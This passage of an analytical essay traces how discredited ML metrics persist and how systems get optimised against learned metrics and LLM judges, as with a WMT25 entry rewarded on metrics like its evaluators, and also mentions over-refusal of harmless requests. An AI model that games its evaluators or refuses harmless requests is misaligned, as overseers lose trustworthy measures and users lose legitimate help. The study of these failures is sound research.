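| ROUGE | 2004 | 2017 | None | In use in 2025 | – | At least 8 years |
| RMSE for recommenders | 2006 | 2010 | None | About 2013 | – | About 3 years |
| Sampled ranking scores | 2010 | 2019 | None | In use in 2023 | – | At least 4 years |
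| Views on YouTube | Before 2011 | 2011 | 2012 | 2012 | About 1 year | About 1 year |
| Atari without sticky actions | 2013 | 2015 | 2017 | In use in 2022 | 2 years | At least 7 years |
| SNLI | 2015 | 2018 | None | In use in 2026 | – | At least 8 years |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | February 2026 | February 2026 | Unclear | Same day | Unclear |
| SWE-Bench Pro | September 2025 | February 2026 | July 2026 | Unclear | 134 days | Unclear |

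Most of these dates come from publications and are firm, but choosing which publication counts as the first proof takes judgement. For ROUGE, the date is 2017, when Paulus and colleagues trained a model on the metric and got worse summaries. But *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues, 2024) cites doubts about such metrics from as early as 2009. For Atari, the date is 2015, when the Brute outscored the best learning method. If the first proof was instead the 2017 experiment with sticky actions, there was no delay, because the same paper introduced the new rule. YouTube's 2011 discovery was private. OpenAI announced its findings on SWE-bench Verified and its withdrawal together, so the dates don't show how long the company took to act on what it knew.

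The dates for adoption and disuse are the least certain. Researchers used RMSE before the Netflix Prize, and the 2010 date for sampled rankings is the year of an early paper that used them, not the year the practice became common. The disuse date for RMSE rests on a remark in *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems* (2023) that the field had moved from error measures to ranking measures about a decade earlier. Whether WMT's 2022 advice was an official revision is also debatable, since the organisers control only their own contest.

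The table can't show that fields have become faster at abandoning discredited metrics. A benchmark released in 2024 has not had time for a 16-year delay, and the table includes only metrics whose flaws someone noticed.

In these cases, the response was faster when somebody controlled the score. YouTube, the maintainers of the Atari software and OpenAI each acted within about two years. ROUGE, RMSE and sampled rankings are formulas that anyone can compute, and SNLI is a dataset that anyone can download, so no one could stop other researchers from using them. Even after the Atari maintainers changed the rules, some researchers kept using the old test for years.

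### How many papers still report the old score

The best counts of how many researchers keep using a discredited metric come from machine translation. In *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021) examined 769 papers from 2010 to 2020 that compared translation systems. All of them appeared at least four years after the first BLEU counterexamples, yet 98.8% reported BLEU. The share that relied on BLEU alone, with no other metric and no human judges, was 74.3% over the whole period and 82.1% in 2019 and 2020, even though the evidence against BLEU had grown.

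Translation researchers had plenty of alternatives to BLEU. Marie and colleagues counted 108 new metrics from the same decade, all supposedly better. Of these, 89% never appeared in a translation paper at the field's main conferences, apart from the papers that proposed them. Only RIBES and chrF appeared in more than two papers.

A later survey suggests some movement in translation research. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) used language models to extract the evaluation methods from thousands of papers published between 2020 and 2025. BLEU appeared in 81.5% of the translation papers. The learned metric COMET rose from fourth place in 2021 to second in 2022 and has stayed there, behind BLEU.

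BLEU's use may have fallen less than the drop from 98.8% to 81.5% suggests. Marie's group read the papers themselves and included only those that compared at least two systems. The later survey covered a different set of conferences, and its language models let in some papers that human readers would have excluded. Yang and colleagues also found that researchers usually add newer metrics to BLEU and ROUGE instead of dropping the old ones. So BLEU may be losing its place as the only evidence in a translation paper, which matters more than whether papers still report it.

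No comparable count exists for Atari, but a few papers describe their own practice or other people's. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) used sticky actions in all its experiments. *First return, then explore* (2020) reported that many recent papers still used the older remedy of random idle steps, and tested its own agent with both so that its conditions would be at least as hard as theirs. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) gave its main results without sticky actions and repeated them with sticky actions in a separate section. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) did the reverse, using sticky actions by default and adding a run without them as a check. The change may therefore have taken about seven years, but four papers are too few to date it precisely.

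There is even less evidence on sampled rankings. Four years after Rendle's proof, *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems* described their use as widespread, including in well-cited papers at prestigious conferences.

Companies that announce new language models, by contrast, mostly highlight recent benchmarks. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted in 139 model releases during 2025. Nearly 72% of the benchmarks were from the previous three years.

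Published criticism made little visible difference to developers' use of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reviewed the exam and reported that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted the official answers to about 29% of its text-only chemistry and biology questions. More than 60% of the exam's mentions in developers' announcements that year came after the review. If the mentions had been spread evenly over the year, about half would have come after it, so developers were citing the exam more often than before. However, the exam was new, and its use might have grown even faster without the criticism.

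### Why researchers keep reporting a score they distrust

Some researchers keep using a faulty metric so that they can compare their results with older ones. *A Systematic Review and Replicability Study of BERT4Rec for Sequential Recommendation* did this carefully. It reported results on full rankings beside those on sampled rankings, and used full rankings alone wherever it had no older results to compare against.

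In 2019 and 2020, nearly 40% of machine translation papers compared their scores with numbers copied from earlier papers. To test whether such comparisons were reliable, Marie and colleagues took one system's Japanese-to-English translations and processed the text in several common ways before scoring it. Changing the capitalization, the punctuation and how the text was split into words raised the BLEU score from 25.5 to as much as 27.8. A Chinese-to-English system's score rose from 36.6 to 39.5. The translations themselves were the same each time, but the increases were larger than the one or two points a typical paper reported as its gain.

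SacreBLEU, a free program, had offered a standard way to calculate BLEU since 2018, but papers that copied scores did not always use it. Schmidtová and colleagues report that 63.6% of the 2023 text-generation papers that used BLEU gave no details of how they had calculated it. Comparability was probably not the main reason for keeping BLEU, because researchers would then have taken more trouble to make the scores comparable.

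In *Why do we still use 18-year old BLEU?* (2020), Ehud Reiter, who had reviewed the evidence on BLEU two years earlier, suspected that researchers treat a metric like the scoring rule of a computer game, where they want to beat the other players and don't much care what the points mean. On this view, the first plausible metric in a series of contests will persist, because established players have spent years learning how it behaves and will resist a change.

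The idea that researchers defend a score because they have invested in it fits BLEU and ROUGE, and it accounts for the carelessness about comparability. It fits RMSE badly. RMSE was the scoring rule of the Netflix Prize, yet recommender researchers had mostly moved to ranking measures within a few years of the prize's end. Koren, one of the three researchers who published the case against RMSE in 2010, had been on the winning team. Some of the Atari benchmark's developers also wrote the program that exposed its flaws. People who have invested in a score don't always defend it, and they may know its faults better than anyone.

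Researchers also keep using metrics out of habit. Schmidtová and colleagues looked at how researchers justified their choice of metrics in 110 papers from 2023. For 76.9% of the uses, the paper gave no reason, and for another 10.3% it said only that earlier work had used the same metric. Researchers cited the metric's agreement with human judgement in only five of more than 600 cases. Orr and Kang use the term "peer-washing" for the way frequent use makes a benchmark look as if the community has vetted it. A newcomer who sees BLEU in hundreds of published papers may reasonably assume that somebody has checked it. Highleyman warned users that his punch cards were an incomplete standard, but such warnings tend to get lost as more people use the data.

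Cost helps explain why researchers kept using BLEU instead of human judges, who are expensive, but it can't explain why they ignored chrF. Both metrics are almost free, and chrF has the advantage that it doesn't depend on how a program splits text into words. In two of the 2020 WMT contests, chrF ranked the same system first as human judges did, while BLEU ranked a different one first, though two contests are a small sample.

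Sampled rankings best fit the explanation that researchers delay because a better method takes more computing or effort. *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems* traces sampling to the extra computing that researchers needed once they moved from error measures such as RMSE to ranking measures. Yet researchers also sampled on small datasets such as MovieLens, where it saves little computing. Sticky actions took years to become standard even though they require almost no effort, since researchers can turn them on or off in *Dopamine* with one line in a settings file.

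Resistance to sticky actions may have been partly justified. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* suggests that sticky actions gave one part of its training method wrong information about what the agent had done, and that a different version of the rule would have lowered its scores less. Researchers have a defensible reason to delay adopting a replacement when it has faults of its own.

Some fields also had no agreed successor. A translation researcher who dropped BLEU had 108 candidates to choose from and could expect few others to pick the same one. Reiter described a related problem, in which nobody uses a new metric because it lacks evidence, and it lacks evidence because nobody uses it. He doubted that this was the real obstacle, because researchers used BLEU even for tasks where his own review had found that it worked badly, and ROUGE dominated summarisation with much weaker evidence behind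 it.

Later events support his doubt. By 2022 COMET was clearly the most popular alternative, but researchers added it to their papers without removing BLEU. Naming a successor quickly also has risks, as OpenAI found with SWE-Bench Pro.

Reviewers can penalize researchers who drop a discredited metric before the rest of their field does. Marie and colleagues quote a reviewer for a 2017 conference who was suspicious of a paper because it reported a rival metric, METEOR, but not BLEU. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer scientists about leaderboards for language models. All three who worked on language processing said that reviewers expected a comparison with the best current models. The four who worked on human–computer interaction, computer systems or privacy reported no such pressure, so the demand seems to come from a field's customs. These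 interviews are only indirect evidence about metrics, because the reviewers were asking for comparisons with particular models rather than for a particular metric.

Sadeghi and colleagues' main finding is that all eight participants distrusted leaderboards and used them anyway, as a rough guide, but their detailed results are less clear-cut. Five had known little or nothing about leaderboards before the study, and only three described using one to narrow down a choice of models. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from colleagues. All eight were students or postdoctoral researchers, recruited through one university department and its contacts. The interviews explain how a person can distrust a ranking and still consult it, but they can't show how common this is.

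### Who has the authority to retire a metric

*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* describes how, in the late 1980s, DARPA chose the problems, divided them into tasks and paid the winners. If DARPA had lost faith in word accuracy, it could have announced a different contest the following year.

Technology companies later outspent governments on AI research and took over much of this power. Ken Church, a former research director at the Chinese company Baidu, told Koch and Peterson that "NIST no longer matters". Baack and colleagues found that 43.9% of the people who wrote the benchmarks in their 2025 sample worked in industry and 39.0% in universities. For benchmarks published in 2025, the figures were 49.3% and 33.0%.

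How much an organiser can do depends on what it controls. YouTube ran the system that used its metric, so its decision took effect at once. The maintainers of the Atari software could not stop researchers from switching sticky actions off, but once these were on by default, as in *Dopamine*, researchers had to deliberately choose to run the old test. WMT's organisers could only give advice, because translation researchers publish mostly at other conferences, whose reviewers could keep asking for BLEU.

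Those conferences come closest to having authority over a formula like BLEU. Marie and colleagues proposed a guideline for them, with a simple scoring method that a reviewer could apply to any translation paper. Reviewers who now delay the change by asking why BLEU is missing could instead ask what supports its use.

A company that owns a benchmark can also retire it for self-serving reasons. In Baack's data, 63.2% of benchmarks appeared in only one developer's announcements, and OpenAI highlighted ten that it had created itself. A company that stops reporting a benchmark may have found a fault in it or may have begun to score badly, and outsiders can tell which only if the company publishes its reasons. OpenAI published its reasons for both coding benchmarks. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that researchers have only begun to study who has the power to establish benchmarks. Who has the power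 to retire them also deserves study.

### The case for keeping a flawed benchmark

Moritz Hardt accepts nearly everything critics say about benchmarks but still defends their record. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he distinguishes a benchmark's scores from its rankings and argues that the rankings have held up remarkably well. A system's accuracy on one set of images is a poor guide to its accuracy on another, but the order of the systems usually stays the same. Popular systems rank in much the same order on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, as on the far larger ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web data designed to resemble ImageNet only in size. When they trained the best-known ImageNet systems on it from scratch, the ranking was the same.

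If Hardt is right, a field that abandons a benchmark as soon as someone finds a fault in it can lose a useful tool. The first DARPA contest supports him, because a metric that ignored meaning still identified the better method. The ImageNet replication by Recht and colleagues also supports him.

However, several of the scores in the table ranked systems incorrectly. BLEU put Systran below two systems that human judges considered either no better than Systran or worse, and sampled rankings made the worst film recommender look the best. Hardt's strongest evidence concerns systems of similar design, trained on the same data for a single task. BLEU also ranked systems well under roughly those conditions, but it went wrong when the comparison included a different kind of system.

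Hardt himself says the old stability doesn't extend to current language models. Developers train them on different and often undisclosed data, so a weaker model may have been better prepared for the test. He suggests training every model on the same task-specific data before comparing them. Many benchmarks also combine several tasks into one ranking, so the result depends on which other models are included.

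Suppose a benchmark ranks models on three tasks and adds up their positions, with the lowest total winning. Model A beats model B on the first two tasks, and B beats A on the third. A's total is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 and B's is 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, so A leads. Two weak models then enter. They come last on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third, pushing A to fourth on that task. A's total is now 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 and B's is still 5, so B leads, although neither model has changed. Hardt argues that a combined ranking becomes more sensitive to such irrelevant changes as its tasks become more varied.

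By October 2026, Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) described him as believing that AI benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable, so his defence applies mainly to the benchmarks of the 2010s.

Koch and Peterson agree that benchmarks drove progress but assess the drawbacks differently. They distinguish formal evaluation, in which a central body scores everyone on one or two values, from what they call organic evaluation, in which researchers slowly decide what a result is worth by reviewing, citing and building on it. In organic evaluation, researchers weigh accuracy against simplicity, efficiency and how well anyone understands the method. Machine learning had both kinds until the 2000s. For example, papers often included a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the amount of training data and so rewards methods that need less of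 it. Tables that list only accuracy have largely replaced these curves.

Koch and Peterson argue that once a high score is the main route to publication, the safest career choice is to make small improvements to the leading method. They estimate that research on deep learning grew rapidly from 2013, while work on other approaches stagnated. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) repeats their point that existing tests suit deep learning, because developers can reliably raise its scores by making models larger.

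Benchmarks can't be the whole explanation, as Koch and Peterson acknowledge. Cheap graphics processors, huge datasets and the budgets of a few companies also favoured deep learning. Shared tests have also helped unfashionable methods. Linguists had dismissed the statistical approach to speech as "dumb engineering" before it won DARPA's contest, and neural networks were out of favour when one beat every rival on ImageNet in 2012. Benchmark results can overturn a field's opinion of methods quite quickly, but overturning its opinion of the benchmark itself depends on the slower kinds of judgement that Koch and Peterson think the field has neglected.

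## Choosing a replacement and watching it in turn: learned metrics and LLM judges

By 2022 the leading candidate to replace BLEU was COMET, a learned metric (a model trained on human ratings to predict how people would score an output). Its scores matched human ratings much more closely than BLEU's did, and it has remained a recommended successor far longer than SWE-Bench Pro did. But developers soon began to optimise their systems for COMET, and its scores for those systems became too high. Many researchers have since turned to LLM judges, which developers can optimise for in the same way.

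### How COMET scores a translation

COMET is a language model, already trained on text in many languages, with an added final layer that outputs a single number. It was then trained on translations from WMT's yearly contests that people had rated from 0 to 100. For each translation, the model received the source text, the translation and a human reference, and training moved its output closer to the human rating. A related version, COMETKiwi, works without a reference.

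BLEU gives no credit for "interfering" where the reference has "meddling". COMET is built on a language model, which represents words of similar meaning with similar numbers, so it can treat the two as nearly equivalent. COMET also uses the source text, which BLEU ignores. This probably explains most of its advantage.

However, COMET was trained only on the kinds of translation submitted to the contests. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (Zouhar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested it on other kinds of output. These are its average scores for English-to-Ukrainian translation, on a scale from 0 to 1.

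| Output | COMET |
|---|---|
| An online service's Ukrainian translation | 0.832 |
| The same service's Russian translation | 0.807 |
| The same service's Chinese translation | 0.540 |
| Unrelated Ukrainian sentences | 0.472 |
| Nothing | 0.329 |

A system that produced Russian by mistake would lose only 0.025 points and could outscore a mediocre system that produced Ukrainian. An empty output should score zero, but COMET was probably never trained on one. For German to English, COMETKiwi scored eight of the service's 550 real translations below an empty output.

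Scores also depend on the software version. One system's English-to-Chinese translations scored 0.911 with an outdated version and 0.862 with the current one, while its English-to-German score rose from 0.796 to 0.837. Zouhar's team found that 50 of 417 papers that used COMET didn't report which COMET model they used.

These faults have simple remedies. Zouhar and colleagues recommend scoring empty or wrong-language outputs as zero, reporting the version used, and checking for malformed output with BLEU or chrF. It is harder to stop COMET from learning irrelevant cues. They trained a COMET model on translations labelled with the year of the contest. Ratings had risen over the years, so changing the label on the same test translations from 2019 to 2021 raised their average score from 0.737 to 0.749. Real translations don't carry such labels, but subtler features typical of highly rated kinds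 of text could have the same effect.

### Choosing the candidate with the best score

The procedure that Freitag's team used at Google in 2021 is called minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding. It compares each of a system's N candidate translations with the others, using a metric M, and keeps the highest scorer. The score of candidate h is an average over every candidate h′:

score(h) = (1/N) × Σ M(source, h, h′)

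If the candidates represent the range of reasonable translations, this picks the one that is least wrong on average. But it also selects for the metric's errors. Suppose a system generates 20 candidates per sentence, and quality and metric error vary independently among them, each with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of 20 draws averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen candidate scores 1.87 × 1.41 = 2.6 points above average, and half of that is error. A longer test doesn't remove this error. Random errors usually cancel out over a thousand sentences, but this system tends to pick candidates whose errors raise their scores, so its average stays 1.3 points too high.

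Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call this metric interference, meaning that the same metric, or a related one, both shapes a system's output and evaluates it. They generated 20 candidate translations of each sentence in an English-to-Chinese test and used different metrics to choose among them. For comparison, they used greedy decoding, which builds a single translation by adding the most probable next word at each step.

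| Translation chosen by | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 87.27 |
| COMET | 40.21 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 87.95 |
| BLEURT | 39.14 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 87.61 |

In an ordinary comparison of two systems, a gain of more than one COMET point would mean that people preferred the higher-scoring system more than 90% of the time. Here BLEU fell by more than four points and BLEURT fell slightly. The drop in BLEU doesn't prove that the translations got worse, since BLEU also fell when Google's translations improved, and human raters usually prefer the results of MBR decoding with a learned metric. But it is hard to tell how much of the COMET gain is real.

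For comparison, Pombal's team looked at an improvement that involved no metric, replacing a translation model with one ten times larger. COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for more than 70% of sentences. When the improvement came from choosing translations by COMET, the two metrics agreed for only about 63% of sentences, and for about a third COMET rose while chrF fell. The team found the same distortion when they compared COMET with human ratings from WMT's 2024 contest. One system in the contest, which had chosen its translations by COMET, ranked first on automatic metrics in every language pair, but not with human raters.

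Using a metric to select training data did less damage. Pombal's team trained small models on 80,000 examples selected from 10 million using different metrics. Each model scored best on the metric used to select its data, but on most metrics the models trained on filtered data scored higher than one trained on a random sample.

### Why a second metric is distorted too

The usual precaution is to choose with one metric and evaluate with another, but this works only if the two make different errors. In the example with 20 candidates, the chosen translation is really 1.3 points better than average, and a second metric with independent errors would show that gain. If the two metrics' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the second would show a gain of about 2.0, because half of the first metric's error would carry over.

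Learned metrics tend to share errors because their developers train similar models on the same human ratings. Pombal and colleagues found that choosing by BLEURT distorted COMET's scores in much the same way as choosing by COMET did, though less strongly. (Its average COMET score fell slightly in the English-to-Chinese test, but rose in the other three language directions they tried.)

BLEU and chrF have more independent errors, but they are much less accurate. Pombal's team measured how well metrics agreed with human raters on the pairs of systems from the 2024 contest that included the one tuned on COMET. A score of 1 means that the metric and the raters ranked every pair the same way and with equal statistical confidence. COMET scored 0.83, the learned metrics xCOMET and MetricX scored 0.82, and chrF scored 0.60. Switching to another learned metric did not improve agreement, even though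 the system had exploited COMET, and switching to chrF made agreement much worse.

Pombal's team therefore tried to correct COMET instead, with a method called MintAdjust that needs no new human ratings. They train a statistical model to predict a translation's COMET score from its scores on several other metrics, using translations from a system that did not use COMET. They then apply the model to the suspect system's translations. If a translation's other scores usually go with a COMET score of 85 but COMET gave it 90, the corrected score is about 85.

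The correction improved agreement with people only slightly, from 0.8277 to 0.8278 over all pairs and from 0.678 to 0.685 for pairs of strong systems. A version that used only reference-based metrics reached 0.866 over all pairs, but the team compared many versions on the same data, so luck probably contributed to the best score. A correction of this kind cannot remove an error that all the metrics share, and it requires knowing which metric the developers used.

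### The 2025 translation contest

WMT's organisers knew about this problem when they designed AutoRank, the automatic ranking for their 2025 contest. It averaged five scores: three from learned metrics (xCOMET, MetricX and COMETKiwi) and two from LLM judges (GPT-4.1 and Command A) using a prompt called GEMBA. They included GEMBA partly to reduce the bias towards systems that choose among candidate translations. But *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) noted that some teams had already used GEMBA as a reward in training. It warned that the automatic ranking might be biased and said that human ratings would replace it.

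Shy-hunyuan-MT, a model with 7 billion parameters, came first in AutoRank for every language pair except English to Bhojpuri. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reported quite different results from human evaluation, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in the top group for 14 of the 16 pairs that people rated. The table gives human ratings out of 100 for five pairs in which Shy-hunyuan-MT led AutoRank.

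| English to | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Best-rated machine translation | Shy-hunyuan-MT's human rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 78.7 | 79.4 | 1–4 |
| Russian | 80.2 | 83.4 | 2 |
| Japanese | 79.9 | 85.8 | 8–12 |
| Icelandic | 63.2 | 77.6 | 5 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 77.0 | 11–16 |

The organisers suggest that the system's training explains the discrepancy. Its developers had used reinforcement learning, rewarding it with a larger version of xCOMET and with GEMBA run on a different language model. AutoRank's versions of both were evidently too similar to provide an independent check. Shy-hunyuan-MT was still a good system, and in ten language pairs it was the best of the entries that kept to the contest's limits on size and openness, but the metrics had ranked it above better systems.

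The result for Egyptian Arabic has another likely cause. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal language, instead of the Egyptian dialect, and Kocmi and colleagues think metrics that ignore the target language would miss this. COMET's failure to detect the wrong language is the same fault, but here the two varieties are closely related. People rated GPT-4.1's translations 77.0 and Shy-hunyuan-MT's 3.2, yet all three learned metrics scored Shy-hunyuan-MT higher. Both LLM judges put the two systems in the same order as people did, but the GPT-4.1 judge still gave Shy-hunyuan-MT 75 out of 100.

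Automatic scores also influenced which systems people rated. The budget covered human ratings for about 18 systems per language pair, and the organisers used AutoRank to choose them. A good system that the metrics underrated might therefore never reach a human rater, and AutoRank remained the official result for the systems that weren't chosen.

### Checking LLM judges against people

LLM judges spread quickly outside translation. In a survey of text-generation research, Yang and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of papers used one before 2023, compared with 46% in 2025. Human evaluation fell from 51% of papers in 2020 to 43% in 2025, so it is now less common than LLM judges. But judges have not simply replaced people. After controlling for year, task and conference, the researchers found that papers that used a judge were more likely than others to report human evaluation too.

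Only 16% of the 2025 papers reported checking an LLM judge against human ratings, which is about a third of the papers that used a judge. Over the six years of the survey, 179 papers used both human raters and a judge but never compared them. About three-quarters of those had measured at least one quality with both, so they could have made the comparison without collecting new data.

A judge that passes such a check for one quality may fail it for another. In 70 papers the team examined by hand, judges agreed with people moderately well on overall quality, but the median correlation for fluency and for coherence was about 0.4 or lower. Researchers who claim that a system writes more fluently therefore need to validate the judge on fluency.

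Developers can also exploit LLM judges through minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding. When Pombal's team used the judge Prometheus 2 to choose Chinese-to-English translations, the judge's average rating rose from 3.54 to 4.06, but their COMET score fell from 81.58 to 80.78.

A second LLM judge is a weaker safeguard than it seems. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) asked several language models whether each of thousands of summaries was supported by its source article. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed 89% of the time, while human raters agreed with one another only 73% of the time. Yet both models matched the human answers less well than an older metric trained for this task, so they probably share many of their mistakes.

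LLM judges sometimes beat learned metrics, though. Gehrmann also tested COMETKiwi, a small learned metric from 2022, on pairs of translations that are hard to rank. It picked the translation people preferred 86% of the time for English to Chinese, against 80% for GPT-4o, but only 59% of the time for Chinese to English, against 77% for GPT-4o. The best choice depends on the task, so a field has to test both.

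### Errors in human evaluation

Human ratings are the standard for all these comparisons, but many researchers collect them carelessly or describe them poorly. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 papers in which people evaluated long generated texts, excluding translations. They checked each paper for 20 details needed to repeat the evaluation, such as the instructions and the number of raters. The median paper gave seven, and none gave all 20. Only 9% reported statistical measures such as confidence, and in none had the researchers calculated beforehand how many ratings they needed.

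Among the papers that reported these figures, the typical evaluation used three raters and 170 outputs. With 170 independent judgements, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a preference only if people choose the better system about 61% of the time. Preferences between leading systems are often weaker than that. When a paper omits such details, readers can't tell whether its evaluation was careful.

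WMT documents its ratings well, but their reliability varies. In 2025 the correlation between raters who scored the same translations ranged from 0.17 for Maasai to 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic, and was only 0.23 for English to Chinese. A researcher who reviewed the Serbian ratings found obvious errors that raters had missed and correct passages they had marked wrong. Serbian has two alphabets, and some raters had penalised translations in the unexpected one, giving them scores from 10 to 90. When the researcher re-rated 40 documents, Gemini still beat the human translation, but two other systems seemed to have scored too high the first time.

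These problems are mostly easier to fix than an exploited metric. Random disagreement between raters averages out as they rate more outputs, whereas a bias that a system has learned to exploit remains no matter how long the test is. But people have biases too, and developers can exploit them, as Meta's experimental version of Llama 4 showed on Chatbot Arena. Human ratings are safest when developers haven't been tuning their systems to please the same kind of rater.

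### What the safeguards cost

The easiest safeguard is a held-out metric, which developers use only for checking, never for training, tuning or selection. Gehrmann recommends that people who build metrics and people who build reward models share their methods, but not substitute metrics for reward models or the reverse. A single company needs little more than discipline to keep a metric held out. In a public contest, a metric stops being held out once teams know about it, as happened with GEMBA. Organisers could choose the final metric after the deadline for entries, although the 2025 contest suggests that a new version of a popular metric would not be different enough.

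Human ratings for the final ranking take far more work. Based on the rating times WMT published for 2025, each language pair took between about 50 and 220 hours, or roughly 2,100 hours for 14 pairs. To save effort, the organisers had people rate only half of the test material, choosing the texts on which the systems' translations differed most. Metrics will therefore keep their role in everyday development.

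Tests also need new items. For 2025 the organisers collected recent texts, including news from February and social media posts from March and April, so that few systems could have seen them in training. They then used a model to predict which texts would be hard to translate and kept the hardest, after checking by hand that these weren't simply garbled. The 2026 contest added languages such as Kazakh and Northern Sámi, and instructions on how to translate each text (Kocmi, 2026, *WMT26 General MT shared task*). But changing the test each year means that scores from different years are no longer comparable.

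Harder texts are also harder for the people who write the references. In 2025 the human translation was in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs. *REBEAL* (2026) tested how much bad references matter by adding seven kinds of error to them and re-ranking nine systems. Five kinds made little difference. But swapping names in the references reversed the order of eight of the 36 pairs of systems under chrF, and of two or three under the learned metrics xCOMET and MetricX. References in the wrong language changed the learned metrics' rankings but barely affected chrF's.

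Finally, someone has to keep testing the metrics. WMT does this every year, and the results change. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reported that large language models were good at ranking systems, but that older reference-based metrics were better at scoring individual passages. *Hy-MT3* (2026), quoting the 2026 contest's results, reports that LLM-based evaluators clearly outperformed chrF, COMET and xCOMET. The best evaluator's agreement with human rankings of systems was 0.924 out of 1. Developers could now train translation systems on these evaluators too, as some teams did with GEMBA in 2025.

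Testing metrics regularly doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on the results. WMT had run its metrics contest for 15 years before the organisers advised researchers to stop using BLEU. If the organisers had stated in advance how far a metric's agreement with human judgments could fall before they advised against using it, researchers would have had less to argue about when a metric fell that far.

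## Safety scores that have already been found wanting

A developer who trusts a faulty safety score may release a system that harms people, whereas translation researchers who trusted BLEU too much mostly lost time and some good ideas. Researchers have already found serious problems in four kinds of score that developers use as evidence of safety.

| Score | Target quality | What exposed the problem | Revision | Time to revision |
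|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on images altered to fool a classifier | Resistance to every small alteration | Stronger tests, 2018 | Standard test and leaderboard, 2020 | 2 to 3 years |
| Toxicity score from an automatic classifier | Text that people don't find abusive | Human ratings, 2021 | None known, but the main classifier closes at the end of 2026 | Over 5 years so far |
| Share of harmful requests refused | Avoiding harm while staying useful | Refusals of harmless requests, 2023 | OpenAI's move to judging the answer, 2025 | 2 years |
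| Scores on safety benchmarks | Safety beyond what general capability brings | Correlations with capability, 2024 | None known | Over 2 years so far |

### Image classifiers that seemed robust

An image classifier can label a photograph correctly, then mislabel it after someone changes the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly no matter how anyone alters them within a set limit. Nobody can check every possible alteration, so researchers run a program that searches for ones that cause a mislabeling, and count the images for which it finds none.

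The resulting score is an upper bound on the classifier's true robust accuracy, and a weaker search gives a higher score. Suppose a classifier withstands every allowed alteration on 450 of 1,000 images. If the search finds a weakness in only 330 of the other 550, the classifier scores 67%, although its true robust accuracy is 45%. Researchers can therefore raise the score unintentionally by making a classifier's weaknesses harder to find without removing them.

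Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted by a leading conference that year. Seven had features that stopped the usual search for altered images that fool a classifier from working properly. With better searches, the three researchers defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. Training the classifier on altered images, an older and simpler defence, held up.

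They also listed five warning signs of a failed search, and cautioned that the list might miss some cases. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) report in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that other researchers nevertheless began to treat the list as a sufficient test.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) offered a longer checklist because most proposed defences had turned out to be badly tested, and cited failures going back to 2016. In February 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated 13 more published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, even though their developers had tried to adapt the tests to each defence, as experts recommended. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could automate this kind of testing.

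A month later, Croce and Hein (2020) automated much of this testing in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Their program, AutoAttack, runs four different searches with fixed settings, so developers can't weaken the test by choosing the settings badly. They ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. All but two scored lower than the papers had reported, 13 of them by more than ten percentage points. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, which is compatible with Tramèr's view that some defences need more.

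*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a leaderboard that combines the two approaches. The organisers run AutoAttack on every entry themselves, flag results that look unreliable and invite outsiders to look for attacks that lower an entry's score. They also exclude three types of classifier that automated attacks can't test reliably. This could keep out a good defence, but they accepted that risk to make the ranking more reliable.

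Researchers still use robust accuracy as the score but have replaced the test that measures it, and scores have risen since. On CIFAR-10 images, the defence that held up in 2018 had a robust accuracy of 47%. The best classifier listed in Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026), which covers RobustBench entries up to 2024, reached 75.28% under almost the same limit on how much the images could be altered.

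Bunzel also measured the loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures, which papers on robustness rarely report. The 98 classifiers in the main CIFAR-10 ranking were on average 12 points less accurate on these pictures than the best ordinary classifier, and 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary classifiers of the same or similar design.

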